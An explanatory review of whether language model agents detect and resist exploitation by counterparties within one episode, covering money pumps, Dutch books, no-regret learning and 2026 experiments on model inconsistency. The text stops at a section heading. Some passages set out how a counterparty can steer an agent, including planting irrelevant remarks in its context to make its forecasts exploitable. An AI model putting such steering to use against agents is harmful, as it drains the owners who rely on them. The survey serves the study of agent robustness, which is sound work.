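# Whether language model agents notice and resist being exploited within a single episode

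## Exploitation, episodes and learning inside a context window

A language model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email, a web browser or a payment account, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. In some tasks the agent faces a counterparty, the person or agent on the other side of a trade, game or negotiation, who may gain when the agent loses. Researchers who work on exploitation study whether an agent notices when it repeatedly loses to the same counterparty during one task, whether it then behaves differently, and how much of what it learned remains after the task ends.

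Suppose an agent buys canned drinks for a vending machine. Most wholesalers charge $1 a can, but the agent orders 200 cans from a supplier that charges $1.50, overpaying by $100. If it places this order ten times over one long conversation, the machine's owner loses $1,000. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a similar situation in a benchmark created by Andon Labs, where an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and some of its suppliers are adversarial.

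At its first purchase, an agent has its instructions and a price. By the tenth, it also has a record of nine invoices and nine payments, and perhaps a competitor's price list. Whether the agent orders differently the tenth time is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how a model can learn during a conversation.

### How a model with fixed weights can learn

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In the deployments discussed here, the weights stay fixed whatever the supplier does, but the input changes. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing the probabilities for the next token from the text before it, including its own earlier output. The text it can use this way is its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, compares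 the window to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the model's training data. Each turn of a conversation adds to the window, so the ninth invoice can influence the tenth order in the same way as the owner's instructions. A change in behaviour that comes about this way, with no change to the weights, is called in-context adaptation.

Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write the agent's policy as π_θ(a_t | o_t, C_t), the probability that an agent with weights θ takes action a_t at step t, given its current observation o_t and accumulated context C_t. Between the first purchase and the tenth, θ stays constant while C_t grows.

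Researchers speak of in-context reinforcement learning when the context holds past actions together with their rewards, and performance improves from one attempt to the next. The name is borrowed from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded actions more likely. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "in-context improvement" for the gain that comes as task-related information accumulates. Run and Ding add that merely conditioning on a prompt does not qualify, because the context has to carry evidence that the model can use to improve its later decisions. In the drinks case, an agent that settles on a ceiling of about $1.20 after several bad invoices has learned from the supplier, while an agent that obeys an opening instruction never to pay more than $1.20 has not.

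There is some reason to expect less of this from a model than from a human buyer. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, on programming problems with and without showing it ten earlier attempts at each. When the model saw no attempts, 16.3% of its answers happened to match one of the ten. When it saw the attempts without scores, 34.3% did, and seeing the worst attempt raised the rate of copying it more than seeing the best attempt did. Adding the true scores shifted the model only slightly towards the better attempts. If purchasing works the same way, an agent with nine paid invoices in its context would treat them as examples to copy and be more likely to pay the supplier again. That is far from certain, since a programming problem has no opponent and larger models may weigh scores differently.

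More context can also mislead. Suppose the supplier charged a fair price for the first five orders and then raised it. The early invoices are accurate but no longer reflect what the supplier charges. Run and Ding treat such stale evidence as the central difficulty of adapting through context when circumstances change.

An episode is one continuous run of an agent, during which earlier events can still influence it through its context. A context reset ends or clears that context, and the model starts again with the same weights and no record except what was stored elsewhere. An agent's working state (its open files, partial plans and current hypotheses) disappears at a reset unless a copy exists outside the prompt (*Externalization in LLM Agents*, 2026). A larger context window gives the model more working memory but no storage that lasts from one session to the next (*Memory for Autonomous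 LLM Agents*, 2026). For that, an agent needs external memory, meaning notes, scores or records that sit outside the context and that software supplies to a later one. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, lets a model keep files between sessions, and the accompanying instruction warns that the context could be reset at any moment, erasing whatever the model has not written down. Without such notes, an agent that receives its eleventh order in a new conversation has no record of the first ten.

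Even within an episode, the record may have gaps. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a model may fail to retrieve a fact that is in its context window. The software around the model can also remove information. In early 2026, Anthropic's interface kept earlier messages but dropped the model's private reasoning from earlier turns when a new user message arrived. An agent that became suspicious at the third purchase but didn't mention it in its reply could therefore reach the fourth with the invoices still in its context and no record of its suspicion.

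### Two sure losses in numbers

Long before language models existed, philosophers and economists had constructed agents that predictably lose money. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it had at the start and less money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap to an item it prefers. It starts with A. A counterparty offers it C for A and $1, then B for C and $1, then A for B and $1. The agent accepts each trade because it prefers the item offered to the one it holds. It ends up with A again and $3 less. Its preferences allow the cycle to repeat, and ten cycles would cost it $30.

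Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the original money pump, which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955. A dean charges a professor $20 for each swap among three job contracts, and after three swaps the professor has the first contract again and is $60 poorer. The story is meant to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. The standard money pump assumes what Gustafsson calls myopic choice, in which the agent assesses each trade as if it were the only one it would ever make. It also holds the agent's preferences constant. Such an agent treats the tenth cycle like the first, so the pump describes an agent that does not learn. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models have cyclic preferences at all.

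A Dutch book does the same with beliefs. It is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's stated probabilities, that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a two-bet example, adapted here to deliveries. An agent assigns a probability of 0.51 to a shipment arriving by Friday and 0.51 to it not arriving by then. It will therefore pay $0.51 for a bet that returns $1 if the shipment arrives on time, and $0.51 for a bet that returns $1 if it does not. If a bookmaker sells it both bets, the agent pays $1.02 and gets back exactly $1, so it loses two cents either way. With stakes of $1,000 it would lose $20. The agent loses because its two probabilities add up to 1.02 instead of 1.

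The loss is sure only if the parties place and settle the bets, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an agent can always refuse to bet. The bookmaker can also sell both bets at once, which leaves the agent no time to learn from the first. The agent can then use what it learned only if the bookmaker offers the same pair again later.

### What counts as exploitation

Exploitation here means that a counterparty uses a regularity in the agent's behaviour to gain repeatedly from the agent's avoidable losses. In the drinks case, the regularity is that the agent reorders without comparing prices. Gustafsson observes that losing to somebody who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. An agent that has seen only one price could hardly have known at the first purchase that $1.50 was too much, so that loss does not count as avoidable. Once a competitor's price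 list arrives, paying $1.50 is avoidable.

Bad luck can produce the same accounts as exploitation. If a shortage of aluminium pushes every wholesaler to $1.50, the agent loses just as much money, but nobody has exploited it. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) simulates pure bad luck. An importer's agent faces port delays, surges in demand and failing suppliers, and the program draws all of these shocks before the agent makes its first decision, so no order the agent places can make a shock more or less likely. Losses to an exploiter, however, depend on what the agent will tolerate, and switching suppliers or firmly refusing would end them.

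A deliberate concession is harder to tell apart from plain giving in, since the agent gives something up in both cases. It might pay $1.50 a can because this supplier delivers overnight and the machine is empty. To distinguish the two, a study has to look at both what the agent gives up and what it gets in return. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) do this for simulated car sales in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. For each new offer, they measure how far the agent moves towards what it believes the other side wants, and separately how much it gains on the terms that matter most to itself. A large concession without a matching gain is a warning sign, although in a long negotiation the gain may come several turns later.

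An agent may also overpay because it is following instructions. For example, its owner may have told it to support small local wholesalers or never to haggle. The transcript of its purchases may look just like an exploited agent's. Only the instructions distinguish the two. To be certain, an experimenter can delete the instruction and run the episode again.

### Four things that studies measure

Studies of agents that lose money or points differ a good deal in what they count as success.

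| What a study measures | In the drinks case | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the losses | The agent writes that it is spending too much on stock | Reasoning, messages, answers to direct questions |
| Attributing them to the counterparty and not to chance | It concludes that this supplier overcharges and that prices in general have not risen | Beliefs about the counterparty, trust ratings |
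| Changing strategy | It asks for other quotes, refuses, retaliates or leaves | Actions before and after the losses |
| Losing less as a result | It pays closer to $1 a can for the rest of the episode | Money or points, against a reference |

Recognition covers both noticing that the dealings lose money and identifying the counterparty as hostile. Strategy change refers only to what the agent does, not to what it says about its actions. An agent can succeed at any one of the four and fail at the next.

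An agent may notice its losses but misidentify their cause. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play thirty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. One of its partners played tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the model's previous move. As rounds of mutual defection accumulated, the model increasingly mistook this partner for one that always defects, and kept defecting, although the partner was only copying the model's own defections. The model saw only the last ten rounds, and after ten mutual defections the two kinds of partner look the same. But in 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with a wrong identification, the right one had come up earlier in the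 model's reasoning. Two agents can also misjudge each other this way. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) traces a game in which one agent defected in round 6 as a probe and the two then copied each other's moves out of step. By round 20 each had decided that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end.

A model may also diagnose its situation correctly and still not act suitably. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes this as a knowing-doing gap. When the model Gemma2 27B chose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, it gave correct rationales 89% of the time but often did not act on them. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) decoded three open-weight models' beliefs about their opponent from the models' internal activity. Acting optimally on those decoded beliefs would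 have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games.

An agent can diagnose a problem correctly and still lose money by responding badly. In Deb and Krishnan's importing simulation, four models named 84–88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. On cost, a score of 0 matches a fixed ordering rule that doesn't use the warning signs, and 1 matches a statistical policy that uses the same weekly reports as the models plus the true odds of each shock. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro named problems slightly faster but scored −0.13 and −0.23, worse than the fixed rule. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure with air freight, a four-week lock on shipping rates and far more stock than it could sell. In another, Claude Sonnet 5 stopped ordering by sea while its shelves were empty, because it counted goods stuck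 behind a blocked port as supply. No counterparty caused these losses, so the experiment didn't test how the models would treat a cheat. But a buyer that catches its drinks supplier overcharging could similarly end up worse off than before if it stops buying drinks altogether.

Social settings give similar results. In the car sales studied by Cosentino and colleagues, sellers who received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities got less out of the deal than sellers who received nothing. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents identified a covert adversary within a few negotiations but, without guidance, did not reach significantly better outcomes.

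An agent may also protect itself without understanding its partner. When Das and Dube's model faced a partner that moved at random, it identified that partner only 26% of the time, yet it gave the best move an average probability of 87%. The best move was to defect, which the model tended to do anyway when it was unsure. Defecting when in doubt is a good defence against an exploiter, but it loses the gains from cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner. The agents in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) answered a breach of contract with a breach of their own in 89.5–100% of the relevant games. This retaliation is a clear change of strategy, but it does not by itself show what the agents believed about the other party.

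## What theory says a learning agent can and cannot avoid

An agent that keeps a record of its trades can stop a money pump. Suppose the earlier agent, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, records everything it has held and paid, and refuses any trade that would return an item it has already held but leave it with less money than it had then. It still swaps A for C and C for B, losing $2 in total. It refuses the third trade, which would return A but leave it $3 poorer than when it started. Its preferences are still cyclic, so it would start paying again if it lost the record.

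An agent that remembers the episode can therefore limit its losses without correcting its preferences. Philosophers, however, have mostly asked whether an agent that knows every offer in advance could still lose.

### Foresight, plans and rejected options

An agent that knows the whole series of offers can reason back from the last one, a method called backward induction. If it held B at the third offer, it would pay for A. Accepting B at the second offer therefore means ending up with A after paying $3 in total, which it likes less than keeping C after paying $1. So it refuses the second offer.

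This works because the offers end when the agent refuses one. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, describes a three-round pump in which the counterparty repeats a refused offer in the next round. In the last round the agent will trade whichever item it holds, since it always prefers the next item in the cycle. Working back from there, it finds that refusing in round one would leave it with B and $2 less, and that accepting would leave it with A and $3 less. It prefers A to B by more than a dollar, so it accepts all three times, knowing that it will pay $3 to end up with the item it started with.

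Gustafsson gets a similar result without repeated offers. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent holds A and can pay a small sum to keep it and end the dealings. If it declines, the counterparty will offer it B, and if it declines B, C. The agent knows that it would take C over A at the last step, and therefore B over C at the step before, so it expects to end up with B if it doesn't pay. It prefers keeping A to getting B, even after paying the small sum, so it pays for something it could have kept for free by refusing every offer. This argument only requires the agent to trust its future rationality as long as it has made no irrational choice. It therefore avoids the objection, raised by critics of backward induction, that an agent need not trust its future rationality after it has already chosen irrationally.

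Another escape is resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. Rabinowicz argues that pumps work only against agents that decide trade by trade. An agent that considered all three swaps together would see that refusing them all leaves it with the same item and $3 more. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resoluteness and rejects each as a defence of the preferences:

- An agent that follows its plan while preferring to deviate is choosing against its own preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational.
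- An agent that revises its preferences to fit the plan escapes only by giving up the preferences in dispute. As Gustafsson puts it, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments".
- An agent that makes itself unable to deviate has used an option that the original problem did not contain.
- An agent that dislikes being pumped for its own sake is honouring a sunk cost, because by the last offer it can no longer keep A for free.

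These objections are about whether the preferences are rational, but the owner of a purchasing agent mainly wants to keep the money. Gustafsson is right that software that blocks every order above $1.20 a can changes the decision problem, but the owner wants it to.

The sixth version matters more for AI. A common argument in AI safety is that capable agents will come to maximise expected utility, because anyone could money-pump an agent that did not. Maximising expected utility requires complete preferences: for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose a drinks buyer has no preference between standard delivery at $1.00 a can and overnight delivery at $1.50, and a ten-cent change in either price would not give it one. It might swap the standard contract for the overnight one, and then swap that for standard delivery at $1.10. It would then have the same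 delivery it started with, at ten cents more per can.

One reply to the argument is that the agent can follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the buyer will not accept standard delivery at $1.10 after giving it up at $1.00. Following the rule never requires the buyer to act against a preference, since it had none between the overnight contract and the $1.10 one. Gustafsson objects to the closest form of resoluteness on the grounds that deviating at the last step would not be irrational. That may be right, but it shows only that rationality does not require the rule. An agent can still follow it and keep its incomplete preferences without losing money to this kind of pump. So it does not follow that an agent that avoids exploitation must maximise expected utility.

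The rule helps less when preferences are cyclic. An agent that prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B may swap A for C, but the rule then forbids it from taking B, because B is worse than A. If the agent refuses B and the counterparty offers B again, the rule also forbids keeping C, because C is worse than the option the agent refused, so the agent has no permitted option.

All such rules need a record of what the agent turned down, and a language model's context can supply one. But a record can also do harm. Rabinowicz notes that an agent's earlier choices might equally cause it to refuse a later bet or to accept it. The copying of earlier attempts that Kwon and colleagues observed would be an example of the harmful effect.

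### How long detection takes

The drinks buyer can lose money even if its preferences are ordinary and exactly match its owner's, because it may not know that its supplier is dishonest. Its losses are then evidence of dishonesty, and Bayes' rule determines how much they should change its beliefs.

Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.1, or odds of 1:9, that its counterparty is exploitative. A trade loses $10 with probability 0.9 if the counterparty is exploitative and 0.3 if it is honest. A loss is three times as likely with an exploitative counterparty, so each one triples the odds of exploitation.

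| Straight losses | Odds of exploitation | Probability | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:9 | 0.10 | $0 |
| 1 | 3:9 | 0.25 | $10 |
| 2 | 9:9 | 0.50 | $20 |
| 3 | 27:9 | 0.75 | $30 |
| 4 | 81:9 | 0.90 | $40 |

Even a perfect reasoner with these starting beliefs loses three trades, or $30, if it leaves only when the probability that its partner is dishonest reaches 0.75. Leaving earlier would save money but abandon honest partners more often, and even at 0.75, one in four of the partners it leaves is honest. A more trusting agent, with a prior of 0.01, would need six straight losses to reach the same threshold.

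A clever counterparty will mix fair trades with bad ones. A trade without a loss has probability 0.1 from an exploiter and 0.7 from an honest partner, so each one divides the odds that the counterparty is an exploiter by seven. If the counterparty repeats two bad trades and one fair one, the agent's probability of exploitation reaches 0.75 only at the seventeenth trade, after twelve losses. If the fair trades break even, the agent has lost $120, compared with $30 if the losses had been consecutive. If good and bad trades alternate, the probability never rises above 0.25 and the agent never leaves.

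The agent errs in this last case because it expects an exploiter to cheat nine times out of ten, so a partner that cheats half the time seems more like an honest one having bad luck. With these numbers, the agent's suspicion will fall in the long run even if a counterparty imposes losses on just under 64% of trades. But in a hundred alternating trades the agent loses fifty times, and an honest partner would almost never produce that many losses. An agent that counted its losses, or allowed for exploiters who cheat only half the time, would catch this one. The counterparty also gives up its profit on the fair deals it mixes in.

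### Why low regret is not enough

An agent may have no model of its counterparty at all and just go by results. Learning theorists judge such agents by their regret, the difference between what the best single action would have earned over the whole run and what the agent earned:

R_T = max_a Σ_t r_t(a) − Σ_t r_t(a_t)

Here r_t(a) is the payoff of action a in round t, a_t is the action the agent took, and T is the number of rounds. A no-regret algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T, so its regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does. As Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) point out in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, this comparison takes the sequence of payoffs as given. A strategic opponent chooses that sequence, so low regret does not necessarily protect the agent from exploitation.

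*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies how a seller can exploit a buyer that uses a no-regret learning algorithm. Many standard learning algorithms are mean-based, meaning they rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is far below that of the best action. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a buyer values an item at $0.50 and can buy one in each of 100 rounds. The seller gives the item away for 50 rounds and then charges $1. After the first 50 rounds, buying has earned $25 and not buying has earned nothing, so a mean-based buyer keeps buying at $1 and loses $0.50 each round until the $25 is gone. The buyer has zero regret, because always buying and never buying would both have ended at $0, but it would have kept the $25 if it had stopped buying when the price changed.

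In this simplified version, the seller could have earned as much by charging $0.50 throughout. The scheme can earn more than a fixed price when the buyer's value varies and the seller cannot see it. In the original example, the buyer's value is 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them, and 1 in the remaining quarter. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of 1/4 per round, while giving the item away before overcharging earns 1/3. With more bidding options and careful timing, the seller can take almost all of the buyer's average value of 1/2.

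Braverman and colleagues argue that only somebody who knows how the example is built would find it obvious that the buyer should stop overpaying. In the first expensive round, the buyer cannot tell whether the price is an anomaly or the new norm. It has the same problem as an agent with stale invoices, except that here the seller made the buyer's information stale on purpose.

Never bidding more than the item is worth only partly protects a buyer. In the same example, a seller who starts high and later accepts lower bids still earns 7/24 per round from a mean-based buyer that follows this rule. Braverman and colleagues construct a better defence, an algorithm with low regret towards both single actions and the way it would have played if it valued the item less. A buyer with a value of 1/4 stops buying two-thirds of the way through, and a buyer with a value of 1/2 that used this algorithm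 would learn to do the same. Against this algorithm, the seller can do no better in the long run than charge the best fixed price.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extended the analysis from auctions to two-player games in general. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the payoff per round that an opponent would get by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the learner respond as well as it can. Under mild conditions, an opponent can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner. Against a mean-based learner with three actions, it can sometimes get much more. In the game that proves this, the first number in each cell is the opponent's payoff and the second is the learner's:

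| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent plays Top for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds, and the learner settles on Left. When the opponent switches to Bottom, Left starts to lose, so the learner soon drops it. Middle would now earn 1 per round, but it would have lost 500 in the first half, so its running total stays negative until the very end. The learner plays Right instead, because its total is zero. The opponent then collects 2 per round and ends with roughly 1,000, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0. The learner ends with roughly nothing, although it could have earned about 500 by switching to Middle.

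A learner that had forgotten the first half would have chosen Middle. This opponent profits because the learner remembers every round and gives old rounds as much weight as new ones, so more context does not always make a learner safer.

Deng and colleagues also find that an opponent cannot beat the Stackelberg value by more than a vanishing amount per round if the learner has only two actions, if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, or if the learner has no swap regret. No swap regret is a stricter standard. It requires that, for each action the learner took, no other action would have done better over the rounds in which the learner took it. The learner above falls far short of this standard, since Middle would have beaten Right in almost every round in which it played Right.

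Low regret does limit exploitation when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives the example of a goalkeeper who favours the side that has been more rewarding to cover in past penalties. A kicker who knows the goalkeeper's learning rule can exploit this, even if the goalkeeper's information is noisy. With a common choice of learning rate and under certain conditions, the kicker's total extra payoff over T kicks grows at least in proportion to √T, but the no-regret guarantee means that the extra payoff per kick shrinks towards zero. This limit does not carry over to trade, where a sale can benefit both sides.

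The difficulty of planning an attack also gives a learner little protection. In *The Complexity of Strategizing*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a near-optimal way to steer a mean-based learner in games where both sides can gain. But a seller does not need the optimal scheme, and giving away free samples before raising the price takes hardly any computation.

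Whether these results apply to a language model depends on how the model weighs past payoffs, which is an empirical question. The guarantees also concern long runs, so they mean little for an agent that makes only ten purchases.

### Must a next-word predictor be exploitable?

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models are exploitable because of how they produce text. A model assigns probabilities to possible answers, then either gives the most likely one or samples from them. Goldstein assumes that these probabilities reflect a consistent view of what the sentences mean (semantic coherence), but the answers can still be inconsistent.

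Suppose a shipment might arrive on Monday, on Tuesday or later, and the model gives weight to three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Monday | Tuesday | Monday or Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model gives the most likely answer to each question, which is 30% for Monday and 40% for Tuesday. But for "Monday or Tuesday", it answers 30%, because two hypotheses agree on that figure and together outweigh the first hypothesis. If it trades $100 bets at these prices, it will buy the Monday bet for $30 and the Tuesday bet for $40, then sell the combined bet for $30, losing $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses and give consistent answers of 21%, 25% and 46%.

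Choices can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.4 to the ranking A > B > C and 0.2 each to B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A. It then favours A over B, B over C and C over A, each by 0.6 to 0.4, just as majority votes can form a cycle. The model can therefore be money-pumped even though every ranking it considers is consistent. Sampling makes this worse, because the model's choices can sometimes form a cycle even when only two rankings have any weight.

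The argument applies only if the model is uncertain about which ranking to follow. If a single ranking has more than half the weight, a model that picks the likeliest answer will follow that ranking and never cycle. Goldstein expects uncertainty to persist because training rewards a model for matching varied text and penalises extreme predictions. This reasoning is less convincing for models trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers rather than matching the variety of answers in text.

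Reasoning weakens the argument further. Goldstein's examples assume that the answer comes straight after the question. A model that reasons first can write out the three hypotheses, compute the weighted average of 21%, and then answer. It is still predicting the next word, but its own calculation now leaves little doubt about what that word should be. The model may still reason differently on separate occasions and reach incompatible answers, but next-word prediction alone no longer proves that it is exploitable.

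Goldstein acknowledges that the argument also loses its force when the model can see its earlier choices. If the context already contains probabilities of 30% for Monday and 40% for Tuesday, a capable model can answer 70% for the two together. Goldstein distinguishes the agent of the model, which may be incoherent across conversations, from the agent of a single context, which need not be. The single-context agent resembles a resolute chooser because it sticks with A over C after picking A over B and B over C.

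Such an agent is consistent, so a counterparty cannot pump it within a conversation, but the counterparty can still steer the result by choosing the order of the questions. If the counterparty asks about A and B and then about B and C, the agent commits to A as its favourite. If the counterparty asks about B and C and then about C and A, the same agent commits to B. The counterparty can also spread its bets over several conversations, so that no single context contains the whole losing set.

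Goldstein sees a possible safety benefit in this vulnerability, because people might use money pumps to take resources from a rogue AI, and short contexts would keep it exploitable. The same vulnerability gives someone who has put an agent in charge of buying stock a reason to keep its records intact. But consistency protects the agent only against sure-loss trades, and an agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still pay $1.50 for a $1 can.

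## Tests of whether models hold preferences and beliefs that can be exploited

A Dutch book or a money pump works only if some of the agent's answers conflict. Researchers test current models for such conflicts by asking them many related questions and calculating how much a counterparty could earn by trading on their replies.

### Guaranteed profits from inconsistent forecasts

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked fifteen models to forecast stock returns. They gave each model a stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. In the baseline test, the researchers asked about each event in a separate session, so the model could not see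 its other answers.

In one especially inconsistent set of replies, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two add up to only 0.7833, so a counterparty could buy a $1 bet on each of the two narrow ranges from the model for $0.7833 in total and sell it a $1 bet on the wide range for $0.8167. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the counterparty keeps 3.3 cents on three $1 bets, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

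With 14 events, the most profitable set of bets is hard to spot by eye, but finding it is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly:

guaranteed profit = max_b min_j Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i), where Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1

Here p_i is the model's probability for event i, b_i is the counterparty's stake on that event (negative for a bet against it), and M_ij is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The minimum is the counterparty's profit in its worst outcome, and the maximum is that profit under the counterparty's best choice of bets. The result equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities consistent, so it is zero exactly when they already are. In the example, moving each of the three probabilities by 0.0111 would be enough.

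The most consistent model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. A counterparty betting against it could make an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per unit staked, or about $2 on $1,000 of bets. In 6 of the 100 cases, the profit was at least $10. Against the least consistent model, Mistral Small 3.2, the average was 0.1994, or about $199. More consistent models tended to be more accurate, but accuracy varied much less than consistency, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216.

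Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency. When Andrews and Sarkar asked it each question five times, it gave the same answer every time for 95% of the questions. A counterparty that found a profitable set of bets could therefore expect much the same prices in a new session.

The researchers also added short notes from the person requesting the forecast. Most of the seven notes made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less consistent, including a remark about having had coffee that morning and another about a phone battery being at 70%. The largest effects came from notes expressing the requester's gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and the requester's optimism about the stock. Irrelevant details could raise the guaranteed profit by an order of magnitude. The optimism might be evidence about the stock, but the model's probabilities should still shift together and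 stay consistent. A counterparty usually writes part of an agent's context, so a supplier, for example, could put remarks like these in an email.

Relevant information did not reliably make the model's answers more consistent. Giving the model a tally of how often past returns fell into each range lowered the guaranteed profit, but instructing it to count them itself and start from those proportions raised the profit greatly. Naming the company also raised it, and adding a news headline raised it further. Questions that linked two stocks made the answers less consistent too, adding 0.0024 to the guaranteed profit, more than this model's entire baseline.

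When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in a single query, the inconsistency fell to about what rounding would produce. GPT-OSS-120B can therefore give consistent forecasts when it sees the whole set at once. A trading agent sees offers one at a time, in an order its counterparty chooses. Seeing its own earlier answers might help the agent stay consistent as much as seeing all the questions together would, but this experiment did not test that.

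### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Many people who prefer a likely small prize to an unlikely large one still demand more money to sell the unlikely one. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this inconsistency, known as preference reversal, in 1971.

A preregistered experiment in 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 for preference reversals. The experimenter wrote 28 pairs of gambles and asked each model which gamble in a pair it preferred and what price it would accept for each one. Each question went in a separate call with no memory of the others. The experiment also included eight pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. It used three wordings of the questions, two reasoning settings and ten repetitions, for a total of 25,920 calls.

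To see how a counterparty could profit, suppose gamble P offers a 90% chance of $10 and gamble D a 30% chance of $30, so each is worth $9 on average. A model chooses P over D, but prices P at $8.50 and D at $10.50. If it will both buy and sell at those prices, a counterparty can make three trades:

1. It sells D to the model for $10.50.
2. It offers P in exchange for D, and the model accepts because it prefers P.
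3. It buys P back for $8.50.

The model ends up with no gamble and $2 less, before anyone has played either gamble. The counterparty can then start again.

The first trade assumes that the model would pay as much for D as it would demand to sell it, but the experimenter asked only for selling prices. People typically demand more to sell something than they would pay to buy it, though models may differ. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, asked open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families to price everyday goods such as mugs and notebooks. On average, every model's selling prices were lower than its buying prices. That gap alone would allow a simple pump, in which the experimenter sells the model a mug at its buying price and buys it back at its selling price.

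The gamble experiment measured inconsistency as c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v, where c is the share of choices for P and v is the probability that the model prices P above D, with ties split evenly. If a model chooses P 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, its inconsistency is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 59%. Answering at random with equal odds would give 50%.

With the main wording, average inconsistency was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. The first figure is close to coin-tossing, but the errors were far from random:

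| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses P, prices D higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chooses D, prices P higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Minimum possible, given how often the models chose P and priced it higher | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The models mostly erred in the same direction as people, and a counterparty needs that predictability to plan its trades. The last row separates this systematic conflict from noise. Total inconsistency fell by almost 18 percentage points, but the minimum fell by only 7. Much of the improvement therefore came from a drop in randomness, and a smaller part came from closer agreement between choices and prices. The models rarely made mistakes when one gamble was plainly better, so a general inability to compare gambles does not explain the result. One possible explanation is that choosing draws attention to the probability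 of winning, while pricing draws attention to the size of the prize. The models may also have learned the pattern from descriptions of the human experiments.

Reversals also occur in ordinary purchases. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. Some prompts asked for the most the user would pay for one item, and others asked for the price change that would make two offers equally good. For example, a model might say the user would pay up to $350 for a $300 flight and up to $470 for a $400 flight, which makes the second flight the better deal by $20. If the model also says the second flight would have to be $10 cheaper to match the first, that answer makes the first flight the better deal.

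The two methods clearly recommended opposite offers, which counts as a reversal, in 2.1% to 12.5% of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model. They disagreed about the amount much more often, in 41.7% to 87.5% of comparisons. The reversal rates aren't directly comparable with the higher rates for gambles, because Ford and colleagues counted a reversal only when both estimates were statistically clear, while the gamble experiment counted every disagreement. The gamble experiment also used a design developed to produce reversals.

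### How coherent models are, and how far reasoning helps

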